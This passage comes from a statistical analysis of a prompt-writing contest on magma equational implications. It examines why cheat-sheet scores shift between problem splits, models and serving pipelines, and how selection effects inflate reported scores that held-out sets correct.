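Small magmas refute almost all the false implications in a random sample. Bolan and colleagues tried every magma with two to four elements, about 4.3 billion tables, and found that 524 of them refute over 96% of the false implications among the 4,694 laws. The organisers' guide to Stage 2, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, estimates that a brute-force search for counterexamples settles 40–50% of the normal set. Half of the problems in that set are false, so by that estimate the search refutes at least four fifths of the false ones. The language model also identifies most of them without help. Stored counterexamples therefore add little on normal problems, and on hard problems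 their value depends on whether the author stored the right ones.

Storing the right table can settle a whole family of problems that other methods do not reliably solve. When Ma and colleagues ran their program on problems from the contest's evaluation distribution, they met a family of twelve that share the first law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ z), known as the central groupoid law. The usual algebraic constructions that satisfy this law also satisfy the problems' second laws, so they refute none of the twelve. Giving the program's general search more time did not reliably help. Ma and colleagues then stored one unusual nine-element table, which refuted all twelve.

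A nine-element table has 81 entries and would fit easily on a cheat sheet. It would be almost useless on random problems, because only one random pair in 4,694 has this law first. But if the twelve problems come from the 800 that the organisers published, as seems likely, the law appeared there at least seventy times as often as it would in a random sample, and the table could add more than a point to the score on that set.

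### A sound procedure that depends on the mix

Saha's nine-magma sheet is meant to remove unsound reasoning. The tests in *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB* check the text of a law. Addition of integers satisfies a law exactly when every variable occurs equally often on both sides. The operation that always returns its left input satisfies a law exactly when both sides start with the same variable. The model may answer "false" only if it can name the magma that refutes the implication, so when it is unsure of a test, it should answer "true".

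Suppose the problem is whether x ◇ y = y ◇ x implies x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z. Only one of the nine magmas refutes this implication. It has the elements 0, 1 and 2, and a ◇ b is the remainder of −a − b after division by 3. Swapping a and b doesn't change the result, so the first law holds. But 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 2 = 1, while (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 0 ◇ 1 = 2, so the second law fails and the model should answer "false".

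The smallest counterexample in Tao's example has five elements, and none of the nine magmas is a counterexample. A model that follows the procedure perfectly will wrongly answer "true".

Write c for the catalogue's coverage of the false problems, the share of them that at least one of the nine magmas refutes. A model that makes no slips gets every true problem right and a fraction c of the false ones, so

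accuracy = t + (1 − t) × c

Saha argues that the procedure errs in the safe direction because it never answers "false" incorrectly. That preference is reasonable in mathematics, where a claimed counterexample ought to exist. But a benchmark penalizes both kinds of error equally, so defaulting to "true" loses many points wherever c is low and most problems are false.

Saha published accuracy and F1 but not recall for the private sets. Recall follows from those two numbers if the sets are balanced, as Thakur reports. Let a be the accuracy and TP the share of all problems that are true and that the model answers "true". By definition, F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors), and the errors are 1 − a. Solving for TP gives

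TP = F1 × (1 − a) / (2 × (1 − F1))

For gpt-oss-120b on the normal set, TP = 0.817 × 0.222 / (2 × 0.183) ≈ 0.496. True problems make up 0.5 of a balanced set, so true recall is 0.496 / 0.5, or 99%. The remaining correct answers, 0.778 − 0.496 = 0.282, are false problems that the model answered "false", so false recall is 0.282 / 0.5, or 56%. The same steps give the other rows:

| Private set | Accuracy | F1 | Inferred true recall | Inferred false recall |
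|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 77.8% | 81.7% | 99% | 56% |
| hard | 74.0% | 79.3% | 100% | 48% |
| extra_hard | 49.7% | 66.4% | 99% | 0% |
| order5 | 79.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 60% |

The last two columns are inferences, but they fit the sheet's design well. The model almost never gave an incorrect "false" on any of the four sets, so soundness carried over, even to the longer laws of order5. Nearly all the variation in accuracy came from false recall, which fell from 56% on normal to zero on extra_hard, so coverage did not carry over.

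False recall is only an estimate of c, because a model can overlook a counterexample that is in the catalogue. Anyone could measure c exactly by running the nine tests on the published problems with an ordinary program. The formula also assumes the model follows the procedure. By the same algebra, Gemma's true recall on the normal set was about 7%, so Gemma cannot have been following the procedure.

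Even a sound sheet can score poorly on a mix with many false problems. With the false recall from hard (c = 48%) and the mix from hard1 (35% true problems), its expected accuracy would be 66%, barely more than the 65% for always answering "false". With the 0% false recall from extra_hard and the same mix, its accuracy would be 35%.

Soundness may also explain why Saha's sheet seemed to do worse than no sheet on normal problems. False recall on those problems was 56% with the sheet, compared with about 92% without a sheet in Cázares's runs. The sheet forbids the model from using any counterexample outside the catalogue, but the model is good at finding its own on easy problems.

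Choosing the magmas is a form of tuning. An earlier draft of Saha's sheet had a tenth magma, with four elements, which raised coverage on the harder sets in offline tests. Saha cut it to keep the text short enough for the smaller models. Saha also says that adding magmas is mostly mechanical, and that the hard part is finding ones that refute problems in the test distribution.

The same algebra, applied to AN38's official hard2 scores of 41.0% accuracy and 47.8% F1, gives a false recall of 28%, close to the 25% in Cázares's own pipeline. The approximate official baseline implies a false recall of about 32% without a sheet, so the stored counterexamples probably didn't help with hard2's false problems. True recall differed more between the pipelines, at 54% in the official run and 78% in Cázares's.

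### Lists of specific items

A lookup list is the most extreme case. A sheet that lists the 100 true problems in a practice set and gives "false" as the answer to everything else scores 100% on that set. The chance that a random new problem is on the list is about 1 in 220,000. On any other split, using the sheet amounts to always answering "false", so a respectable score on hard1 would be no evidence that the model had learned anything from the list.

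A sheet that lists laws instead of pairs covers many more problems. If a law forces a single element, one line saying so settles all 4,693 problems in which that law comes first. Some of these laws are very hard to recognise, so a model could gain a good deal from a list of them. But a law takes about 20 characters, so a 10 KB sheet has room for roughly 500, a third of the 1,496 laws that force a single element. The sheet's author has to choose, and the obvious choice is the laws that appear in the public problems. That list would fit the practice sets better than the private ones, even though every line on it would be true.

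The names of 98_hard200 and similar sheets suggest lists of this kind, but their scores rule out a list that ends with "answer false to everything else." On hard3, such a list would have produced a true recall near 0% and a false recall near 100%. 98_hard200 had 56.3% accuracy and 55.9% F1, which imply a true recall of 57% and a false recall of 56%. The model must have reasoned or applied some rule when a problem was not on any list.

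### Merging two specialised sheets

If one sheet is good at true problems and another at false ones, an author might hope to combine them. Cázares tried this with AN35 and AN35b, and the result was AN38. These are the recalls on 50 problems from hard3:

| Sheet | True recall | False recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AN35 | 58.3% | 84.6% | 36 |
| AN35b | 79.2% | 65.4% | 36 |
| Average of the two | 68.8% | 75.0% | 36 |
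| AN38, the merged sheet | 70.8% | 76.9% | 37 |

The merged sheet's accuracy was close to the average of its parents'. If it had kept each parent's better recall, it would have got 41 problems right. In three further attempts at merging, accuracy was at or below the parents' average. Cázares concludes that a fixed text cannot make a model choose the right strategy for each problem, because the model blends competing instructions in proportion to their weight in the text.

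The evidence for blending is weak. The scores of 37 and 41 correct answers differ by only four problems. On all 400 hard3 problems, AN38's recalls were 78.5% and 65.4%, almost exactly the same as AN35b's on the smaller sample and not very close to the average. Without full runs of the two parents, it is hard to say whether AN38 is a blend or mostly the same as AN35b.

The broader conclusion is also too strong, at least for gpt-oss-120b. Saha's sheet is a fixed text that contains a condition, and the near-perfect true recall suggests the model applied that condition. Garg's revised sheet, which improved on both hard2 and hard3, also counts against the conclusion.

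Merging two cheat sheets can be worthwhile even if it only averages their recalls. The parent sheets, AN35 and AN35b, tie on a balanced set. Based on their recalls, AN35 would score about 75% and AN35b about 70% on a set with hard1's mix, and the order would reverse on a set with 65% true problems. A sheet with nearly equal recalls on true and false problems scores about the same on any mix. Its average score is no higher, but it is a safer choice for a user who doesn't know how many of the problems will be true.

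### Whether mathematical content transfers better

Cázares suggests that sheets grounded in theory may generalise better than sheets built by trial and error. The main evidence is an unpublished result from McKenna, a contestant who reported about 70% accuracy on all three contest models with one theory-based sheet. That is unusual if correct, but it concerns transfer between models and does not show that the sheet would stay accurate on differently selected problems.

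Cázares tested four sheets that gave the model a mathematical framework to reason with. They scored 70%, 62%, 60% and 58% on 50 problems from hard3, against a baseline of 68%. Cázares counts all four as failures, although the best one solved one more problem than the baseline. The model typically erred by constructing a plausible argument within the framework and answering "true" to a false problem. Because these runs used a single split, they provide evidence about whether theory helps, but not about whether any benefit carries over to other splits.

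Saha's results are the most useful here because they include one theory-based sheet's scores on four sets. The sheet's performance held up on the longer laws of order5, but its false recall fell to about zero on extra_hard.

A sheet based on theory can still do poorly on a new split. True statements that the model applies correctly hold on every split, whereas a rule of thumb can fail on any split where its pattern breaks. But most problems on a hard split may fall outside what the statements cover, and the model then falls back on a default answer or its own judgement. Heath's decision tree, which contains no mathematics, beat a public sheet of Saha's by 20 points on hard2 and lost to it by 12 on hard3. Neither approach was reliably better, and an author who tested on only one set would have picked the wrong sheet for the other.

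## Changes of model or test pipeline that look like overfitting

We can attribute a change in an aid's gain between splits to the choice of problems only if everything else stays fixed: the model, the company that runs it, the limit on reply length, the template that holds the sheet and the problem, and the rule for scoring replies. If one of these changes along with the split, it can make a sound aid look overfitted or hide real overfitting.

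### The same sheet on another model

Cázares ran two very different sheets on both gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B. AN3c, the sheet tuned on hard1, takes up 4,306 bytes. AN19c takes up 289 bytes and consists of two hints about when an implication is likely to be true and a request for a verdict with brief reasoning. These are the results on hard3:

| Sheet | Model | True recall | False recall |
|---|---|---|---|
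| AN3c | gpt-oss-120b | 45.8% | 80.8% |
| AN3c | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 100% |
| AN19c | gpt-oss-120b | 91.7% | 34.6% |
| AN19c | Llama 3.3 70B | 37.5% | 80.8% |

With AN3c, Llama answered "false" to every problem. That gives 52% accuracy on the 50 hard3 problems that Cázares used for most of these tests, the same as Llama's reported score without a sheet. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that AN3c made no difference to Llama.

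AN19c made gpt-oss-120b lean towards "true", but the same text made Llama lean towards "false". The lean therefore depends on the model as well as the sheet, and an author who balances the two recalls on one model may have to rebalance them for the next.

Cázares blames prompt length, and reports that Llama's true recall falls to about zero with any prompt over roughly 2 KB. Saha's results contradict this. With Saha's 8.7 KB sheet, Llama's true recall is about 67% on the private normal set and 70% on the private hard set, inferred from accuracy and F1 as earlier. AN3c's content, which also pushed gpt-oss-120b towards "false", is a likelier cause of the drop than its length.

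The order of the models can also change with the split. With Saha's sheet, Gemma 4 31B came last of the three models on normal and hard but first on extra_hard. According to *Birkhoff in 8.7 KB*, the sheet ranked 20th among all entries on extra_hard with Gemma, 157th with gpt-oss-120b and 278th with Llama. Between normal and extra_hard, the sheet's score fell by 28 points with gpt-oss-120b and rose by 14 with Gemma. An author who switched from gpt-oss-120b to Gemma between the two sets would see a fall of 12 points, which doesn't match the change for either model.

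Saha also tested the sheet on Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, running on a laptop. It scored 56.0% on 50 problems from hard3, compared with 49.7% for gpt-oss-120b on extra_hard. Saha concluded from this that the sheet contributed more to performance than the model did. But the two runs also differed in their problems, numerical precision and serving software. Saha's public sheet scored 71.0% with gpt-oss-120b on hard3, so the smaller model's apparent lead probably comes from the easier problems.

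### Limits on the length of replies

Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a test pipeline cuts off any reply that reaches a set number of tokens. If a model reasons before it answers, the reasoning usually counts towards this limit.

Cázares ran Gemma with the sheet AN45c on 20 problems under two token limits. Gemma got 10 right (50%) with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 17 right (85%) with a limit of 8,192. The sample is small, but the change in false recall is too large to be luck, because Gemma got none of the ten false problems right under the lower limit and eight under the higher one.

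Cázares's explanation is plausible. AN45c has the model first test whether the first law forces a single element, then search for a counterexample. Under the lower token limit, Gemma ran out of tokens during the search and defaulted to "true". Gemma also answered "true" almost every time through Novita, the provider for the official tests, in a configuration that suppressed its reasoning. Cázares's average for AN45c over the three contest models was 67.7% in that configuration and 77–78% with Gemma's reasoning switched on. In both cases, a reader who saw only the recalls might blame the sheet for a bias toward "true" that came from the pipeline.

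Even an unchanged limit on reply length can produce a drop in score that looks like overfitting, because harder problems tend to need longer replies. The contest allowed 8,192 tokens. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Some providers also cut replies off earlier than they advertise. If a sheet asks for a long procedure, the model may finish it on easy problems and run out of room on hard ones. The new problems do cause the resulting drop in score, but a higher limit might remove it without any change to the sheet.

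Truncation can be hard to spot in the scores. Saha reports that the scorer found an answer in every reply, but the scorer takes the last "true" or "false" in the text as the answer, and a reply cut off mid-argument may well contain one of those words.

### Providers and serving software

The same open-weight model can score differently depending on which company runs it. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) discusses a test of gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition, in which scores ranged from 36.7% to 93.3% across providers. The lowest score came from a company that sells compressed versions of models. Microsoft's Azure service scored 80.0% because its outdated software ignored the requested level of reasoning effort, and it scored 93.3% after a fix.

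Some of these differences appear only on hard problems. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120b. Six ran it with less precise numbers to save money, and they scored 5.5 points lower on a set of competition problems and 9 points lower on a harder set, but showed no difference on simple general-knowledge tests. An author who tuned on easy problems with a full-precision service and tested on hard ones with a lower-precision one would see a drop that looks like overfitting.

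The software that runs a model can change its benchmark score even when the weights are identical. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only this software and kept the weights, prompts, hardware and decoding settings fixed. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. Most scores moved by a few points or less. The largest spread was 16.6 points, for a small reasoning model on school arithmetic. It scored 78.5% with the reference software and 61.9% with Ollama, the program Saha's laptop test also used. On a programming benchmark, the same switch lowered that model's score by only about one point.

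The loss from a change of software depends on the task, so comparing gains within each pipeline may not remove its effect from cross-split comparisons. It would if every score fell by the same amount. Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also found that the effect depends strongly on the model and was larger on factual benchmarks than on tests of social bias.

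Small changes to the template or settings seem to matter less, at least for recent reasoning models on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt template and the randomness setting for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and repeated runs of a single configuration varied about as much. A template that leaves out part of the problem can have a larger effect.

### The disputed scores of AN45c

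The largest unexplained gap in the contest data is between two hard3 scores for the cheat sheet AN45c. It scored 79.25% when Cázares ran it with gpt-oss-120b on all 400 hard3 problems, but 55.5% on hard3 on the official leaderboard. Cázares calls this 23.75-point gap distribution mismatch and suggests that the official sample had more problems on which AN45c's opening test wrongly leads the model to answer "true".

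This explanation only works if the official run used different problems. But as noted earlier, the official scores fit the full 400 problems of hard3, not the sample of 20 that Cázares gives. AN45c's official F1 of 63.7% also fits the full set, since getting 156 of the 195 true problems and 66 of the 205 false ones right gives both that F1 and its official accuracy.

So the official run very probably used the same 400 problems as the local one. If it did, the distribution didn't change at all.

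The recalls don't fit Cázares's explanation either:

| Run on hard3 | True recall | False recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sheet, local | 82.6% | 38.0% | 59.75% |
| AN45c, local | 95.9% | 63.4% | 79.25% |
| AN45c, official (recalls inferred) | 80% | 32% | 55.5% |

True recall fell by 16 points, but it would have stayed high if the opening test had simply produced too many "true" answers. In the official run, the model did slightly worse than it had locally without a sheet.

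The obvious alternative explanation is a difference between the pipelines, but it is hard to say which one. The local run used the provider Together AI, and the official run used DeepInfra through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to providers. Both used 16-bit numbers and a randomness setting of zero. The provider is an unlikely cause, because Together AI and DeepInfra both scored 93.3% in the test that Willison discusses. Cázares also ran AN45c through OpenRouter and DeepInfra on 20 problems and got 90–95%. If its true accuracy on that setup were 55.5%, the chance of getting at least 18 of 20 typical hard3 problems right would be about one in a thousand.

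A fault in the template is another possibility. Cázares had already discarded one local run of AN45c, which scored 56%, because the equations had never been inserted into the prompt. That is suspiciously close to 55.5%. However, a model that never sees the equations gets the same prompt every time, so it should answer "true" about equally often on true and false problems. In the official hard3 run, it answered "true" to 80% of the true problems and 68% of the false ones. The difference is nearly three standard errors, so the model probably did see the equations. (On hard2 the inferred figures are 82% and 86%, which would fit missing equations, but the same fault should have affected both sets.)

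None of this establishes what went wrong. The submitted text may have differed from the one Cázares tested, or the official pipeline may have wrapped it differently. Cázares has released the sheets and evaluation scripts, and SAIR publishes the official models and configuration, so someone could run AN45c through both pipelines on the 400 problems and compare the prompts and replies.

### Two baselines under one name

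Cázares labels the changes in the official hard3 scores of AN38 and AN45c as relative to the official baseline but, as noted earlier, calculates them from the local one. The choice matters:

| Sheet | Official score | Printed change | Against local 59.75% | Against official 56.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AN38 | 65.3% | +5.6 | +5.6 | +9.0 |
| AN45c | 55.5% | −4.3 | −4.3 | −0.8 |

Cázares concludes that AN45c did worse than no sheet on hard3. But its loss against the official baseline is three problems out of 400, which is no evidence of harm.

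The hard2 comparisons use a baseline of 56.3%. Cázares gives this figure for both hard2 and hard3, although a single run on hard2 cannot produce it. The F1 scores beside it are about 53% for hard3 and 65% for hard2, so the two results come from different runs. The accuracies may match by coincidence, or one may have been copied into the wrong place. AN38's loss of about 15 points on hard2 is too large to be explained by an error of a few points in the baseline. AN45c's loss of about 8 points is less certain, because the standard error of that difference is about 5 points even if the baseline is right.

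Most of Cázares's comparisons across splits remain valid. The official scores for the thirteen public sheets all come from one pipeline, so a change of pipeline doesn't explain the large differences between hard2 and hard3, though there is some doubt about AN45c's row. The tests of AN3c and AN38 on four public sets all used Cázares's local pipeline, and their main weakness is small samples. AN45c's gain of 19.5 points over the baseline in the local pipeline is also evidence that it helped on hard3 there.

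The results do not support the claim that AN38 is more robust than AN45c to a change of distribution. That claim rests partly on the local and official hard3 runs, between which AN38 lost 6.5 points and AN45c lost 23.75. If both runs used the same problems, those losses measure robustness to a change of pipeline. When the problems changed, from hard3 to hard2 within the official pipeline, AN38 lost 24 points and AN45c lost 7.5.

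### Separating the pipeline from the problems

Suppose an author scores an aid on split A in an old pipeline and on split B in a new one. The difference has two parts:

score(A, old) − score(B, new) = [score(A, old) − score(A, new)] + [score(A, new) − score(B, new)]

The first bracket is the effect of the pipeline and the second is that of the problems. The score(A, new) measurement is missing, so the most useful check is to rerun the old problems in the new pipeline. For AN45c, A and B both appear to be hard3, so the second bracket would be zero.

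The author should make these runs with and without the aid, because baseline runs alone can miss a fault that affects only the aid. On hard3, the reported baseline differed by 3.5 points between the two pipelines, while AN45c's score differed by nearly 24 points.

Comparing the answers problem by problem also helps, because gains and losses can cancel in the total. In the arithmetic test by Pape and colleagues, switching to Ollama changed the small reasoning model's answer on 27% of the questions, more than the 16.6-point drop in accuracy. Repeating a run in an unchanged pipeline provides a baseline, since it shows how many answers normally change between runs.

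Some faults take only minutes to find. Reading one complete prompt, exactly as the model received it, would reveal missing equations. Counting the replies in each split that hit the token limit would reveal a truncation problem like Gemma's. Provider errors need a separate count, since a scorer may record a failed request as a wrong answer. For gpt-oss models, OpenAI supplies a compatibility test for providers to check their set-up.

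Arithmetic can reveal a misreported sample even when the replies are unavailable. Saha lists extra_hard as 500 problems, but one run on 500 problems cannot produce scores of 49.7% or 31.7%. Both scores fit 600 answers, as do all of Saha's other private scores, which suggests that the organisers ran 200 problems three times. Repeating the same 200 problems gives a steadier score on them, but it is a weaker guide to performance on new problems than testing 600 different ones.

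## Choosing the best of many versions, and what a held-out set corrects

An author who tests many versions of a cheat sheet and keeps the best one will usually report too high a score, even if the model and pipeline never change. Statisticians also call this selection effect the winner's curse, and it is fairly easy to estimate.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose a version has true accuracy p and the author tests it on n random problems. Its score will typically miss p by about one standard error:

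√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the author tests k equally good versions, their errors scatter around zero roughly like draws from a normal distribution, and the author keeps the largest. Write m(k) for the average value of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.16 for 40 and 2.51 for 100. Then

selection effect ≈ m(k) × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Take 40 versions that are all 60% accurate, and 50 problems. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points, and 2.16 × 6.9 is about 15 points. On average the best version will score 75%, so the author will see a 15-point improvement that doesn't exist. The table gives the effect in points for other cases with p = 60%:

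| Problems | 10 versions | 40 versions | 100 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| 200 | 5.3 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

Using four times as many problems halves the effect. Trying 100 versions instead of 10 raises it by only about 60%.

These figures assume that the versions' errors are independent, as they would be if each version were tested on its own random sample of problems. In practice, authors test every version on the same problems. If those problems happen to be easy, all the scores rise together and no version gains an advantage over another, so only luck that the versions don't share adds to the selection effect.

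Let q be the share of problems that exactly one of two versions gets right. For equally good versions, the standard error in the formula becomes √(q/(2n)). Independent versions with 60% accuracy would differ on 48% of problems, which gives the same 6.9 points as before. Light rewordings of one sheet might differ on only 10%, which would reduce the standard error to 3.2 points and the selection effect for 40 versions on 50 problems from 15 points to 7.

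Real versions also differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula that allows for this. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true accuracies and e the standard error from unshared luck. Then

selection effect ≈ m(k) × e²/√(s² + e²)

If s and e are both 6.9 points, the best of 40 versions will score about 21 points above the average version, and half of that lead is real. Picking the version with the highest score is therefore reasonable, but the score overstates how well that version performs by about 10 points.

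Editing a sheet one change at a time has a similar problem. A change that lowers true accuracy by one standard error still has a 16% chance of raising the score. Hu and Tang calculate that when this happens, the score overstates the change's effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 5 points, a change that lowers true accuracy by 5 points but raises the score will look like a gain of about 2.6 points on average.

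### Small samples in the algebra contest

Cázares wrote more than 40 sheets, screened them on 20 to 50 problems each, and ran the most promising on 200 to 400. AN45c scored 90–95% on 20 problems and 79.3% on all 400 problems in hard3.

This fall is weak evidence of selection, because the run on 20 problems used a different provider and Cázares presents it as a check on the result, not as the screening test. The high score could also be modest luck, since 20 problems give only a rough estimate of accuracy. A sheet with a true accuracy of 79% will get at least 18 of 20 problems right about 18% of the time.

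The screening runs on 50 problems were not much better at telling good sheets apart. AN38 got 37 right, while AN35, AN35b and AN43 each got 36, so choosing AN38 on this evidence was close to picking one of the four at random. Its score fell only slightly afterwards, from 74.0% on 50 problems to 71.8% on 400.

The 79.3% is not a held-out score either. The full run covered all 400 hard3 problems, including the 20 that Cázares had used for screening. Those 20 can't have raised the score much. If the model got 19 of them right in the full run, it still scored 78.4% on the other 380. A bigger worry is that Cázares developed the sheet's table of counterexamples partly on hard3, and only a test on new problems could show how much that helped.

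Rerunning the same sheet and keeping the best score can also produce a selection effect, even though the sheet hasn't changed. Cázares's sheet AN3d scored 73.9% in one run and 79.7% in another with identical settings.

### Measured selection effects

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where a model rewrites its own instruction. In each round, the model saw its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. A program kept the best new version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of selection problems. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out problems.

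With 16 selection problems, the final score on those problems exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the task and model. With 256, the excess was 1 to 5 points. The clearest case was a test of sorting bank customers' questions by topic, where loops with 16 selection problems raised their scores on those problems by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

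GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser, showed the same pattern. Hu and Tang started it from a good program it had produced earlier and gave it 16 validation problems. Its validation score rose by 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on their published gains, but someone who reads only the optimiser's log would greatly overestimate the improvement.

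Accepting only statistically significant improvements filters out lucky changes, but it also rejects many good ones. When Hu and Tang tested such a rule with 16 selection problems, it gave up 7 to 12 points of real gain on a question-sorting task. It is better to choose without such a rule and measure the result on other problems.

Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, offer a way to estimate how much of a reported gain chance could produce, using answers that the author already has:

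1. Draw a new set of test problems at random from the old one, with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate each prompt's gain over the starting prompt on this set, and subtract the gain it had on the original set. What remains is noise.
3. Record the largest of these numbers.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the average.

The average is the gain that the best-scoring prompt would show if none were really better than the starting prompt. The method scores every prompt on the same redrawn problems, so it already accounts for luck that the prompts share.

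Marchenko and Somov applied it to 36 prompts for spotting toxic comments. They grouped the comments by the identity mentioned and measured accuracy on whichever group the model handled worst. The best prompt gained 1.9 points, but chance alone would give the best of 36 about 2.7 points. On the whole test of 3,584 comments, the best gain was 0.7 points and the gain expected from chance was 0.8. The formula for independent versions would put that expected gain at roughly 1.5 points, so shared luck seems to have halved it.

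On another benchmark, which asks whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was 3.8 points against a chance level of 1.4. That gain was probably real for the model Marchenko and Somov used for tuning. Two prompts had produced significant gains, but neither helped when they tried both on two other models.

### What theory can guarantee

The simplest guarantee covers k versions that the author fixes before seeing any results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning contests, give the standard result. The probability that at least one of the k scores misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives

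ε = √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n))

For 45 versions, 400 problems and δ = 5%, ε is √(ln(1,800)/800), or 9.7 points. With 95% probability, all 45 scores, including the best one, are within about 10 points of their true values. The expected selection effect for independent versions is about 5 points. The guarantee is wider because it also covers unusually bad luck.

Few authors meet the condition, because most write version 12 after seeing how version 11 scored. The bound can still be applied by counting every text an author might write as a version. There are about 2^80,000 texts of 10 KB, so ln(2k/δ) is about 55,500. With the 1,200 problems that were public at the contest's launch, ε is √(55,500/2,400), or about 480 percentage points. This bound is useless because no score can be wrong by more than 100 points. Getting ε down to 10 points would take 2.8 million problems.

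The bound fails because it has to hold for every 10 KB text, including those that contain the answers to many of the public problems.

PAC-Bayes bounds do better by treating some texts as more plausible than others. Before seeing the tuning problems, someone picks a language model to serve as the "prior". It assigns a probability P to every text, high for a natural sentence and tiny for a string of arbitrary symbols. An author who ends up with a plausible text gets a tighter guarantee. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, use this form:

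true error ≤ tuning error + √((−ln P(text) + ln(n/δ) + 2)/(2n − 1))

They tested the bound on CLIP, which classifies images by matching them to short descriptions, with the language model LLaMA-7B as the prior. For hand-written descriptions on ImageNet, the bound on the error rate was 31.9% and the measured test error was 25.6%. Treating all descriptions as equally plausible raised the bound to 44.8%.

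Akinwande and colleagues also built descriptions by trying about 49,000 words and word pieces at each position and keeping whichever lowered the tuning error most. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of image, the result had a tuning error of 2.3% and a test error of 2.8%, with a bound of 6.3%. Even this large a search hardly overfitted with plenty of images to tune on. With only 20 images of each kind, the tuning error was 2.0%, but the test error was 13.8% and the bound 63.4%.

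*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* studies small tuning sets. In its experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each of 150–300 online comments was hate speech. The prior over prompts was conditioned on a short description of the task, which made relevant prompts more probable. The best upper bound on error was 46.8%, for the prompt "Is this hate speech?", whose test error was 11.2%. Without the task description, the best bound was 88.2%. A guaranteed error of at most 46.8% is only slightly better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question, though bounds above 100% are common in this field.

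In that experiment, a longer prompt that an optimiser had tuned for accuracy alone had the lowest tuning error (8.7%) but a test error of 14.1%. That looks like overfitting, though the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap.

These bounds are useful for a prompt of a sentence or two, but not for a full-length cheat sheet. Suppose the prior encodes text at about one bit per character, which is optimistic for a page of algebra. With 1,200 problems, the square root in the formula is then about 30 percentage points for a 289-character sheet like AN19c and about 170 for a 10,000-character one.

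All these bounds also assume that new problems come from the same distribution as the tuning problems. Two public contest sheets scored at least 97% on hard2, but on hard3 they did about as well as no sheet. A bound calculated from hard2 could be valid and still guarantee nothing about scores on hard3.

### Why a held-out set works

The winning version may have been lucky on the tuning problems, but that luck doesn't carry over to problems that weren't used to choose it. On those problems, its score is right on average. In the formula for ε, k drops to 1, no matter how many versions the author tried or how long the text is. With 400 held-out problems, ε is 6.8 points for both a one-line hint and a 10 KB sheet.

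Even a small held-out set helps. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions of their loops on 64 problems that the loops had not used. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 extra model calls, a tenth of the number the loop had used to test candidates. But an error of 5.7 points is as large as many real gains, and they estimate that detecting a gain of a few points takes a few hundred problems.

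When there are few problems, an alternative to a held-out set is cross-validation, which divides the data into parts and tests on each in turn. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this helps less with prompts than with trained models, because a trained model changes when its training data changes, while a fixed prompt gives the same answers however the data is divided.

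Repeated splitting is still useful if each split repeats the choice of prompt as well as the test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, using shortlists of tuned prompts for 11 models and the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. One of their procedures picks the best prompt on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the scores over ten random splits. Picking and scoring on the same questions gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on average than this procedure.

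Their main tables show a larger excess of 1.0 to 3.1 points. But that excess is relative to a weighted mix of all the shortlisted prompts, so part of it is the winner's real advantage over the others. The smaller figure is a better estimate of the selection effect.

A contest's private problems act as a held-out set for each entrant, so each entrant's private score is right on average. They don't act as a held-out set for the contest as a whole, because the top score is the best of many and is probably a little too high.

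### How repeated use brings the effect back

If an author checks every version on the held-out set and keeps the best, selection inflates that version's held-out score too. Using each result to decide what to try next can inflate the score much more, as Blum and Hardt show with an attack on contest leaderboards. The attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them.

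By a rough calculation, with 400 random lists and 4,000 hidden answers, the best single list would score about 52% and the majority vote about 57%, though the true accuracy of both is 50%. The inflation from picking the best of k lists grows with the square root of ln(k), while the inflation from the vote grows faster, with the square root of k. A cheat-sheet author does something similar by adding one line at a time and keeping every line that raises the held-out score.

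Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less:

1. A contestant submits an entry, and the organiser scores it on the hidden problems.
2. If the score beats the contestant's best published score by more than a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise the organiser publishes the old best score again.

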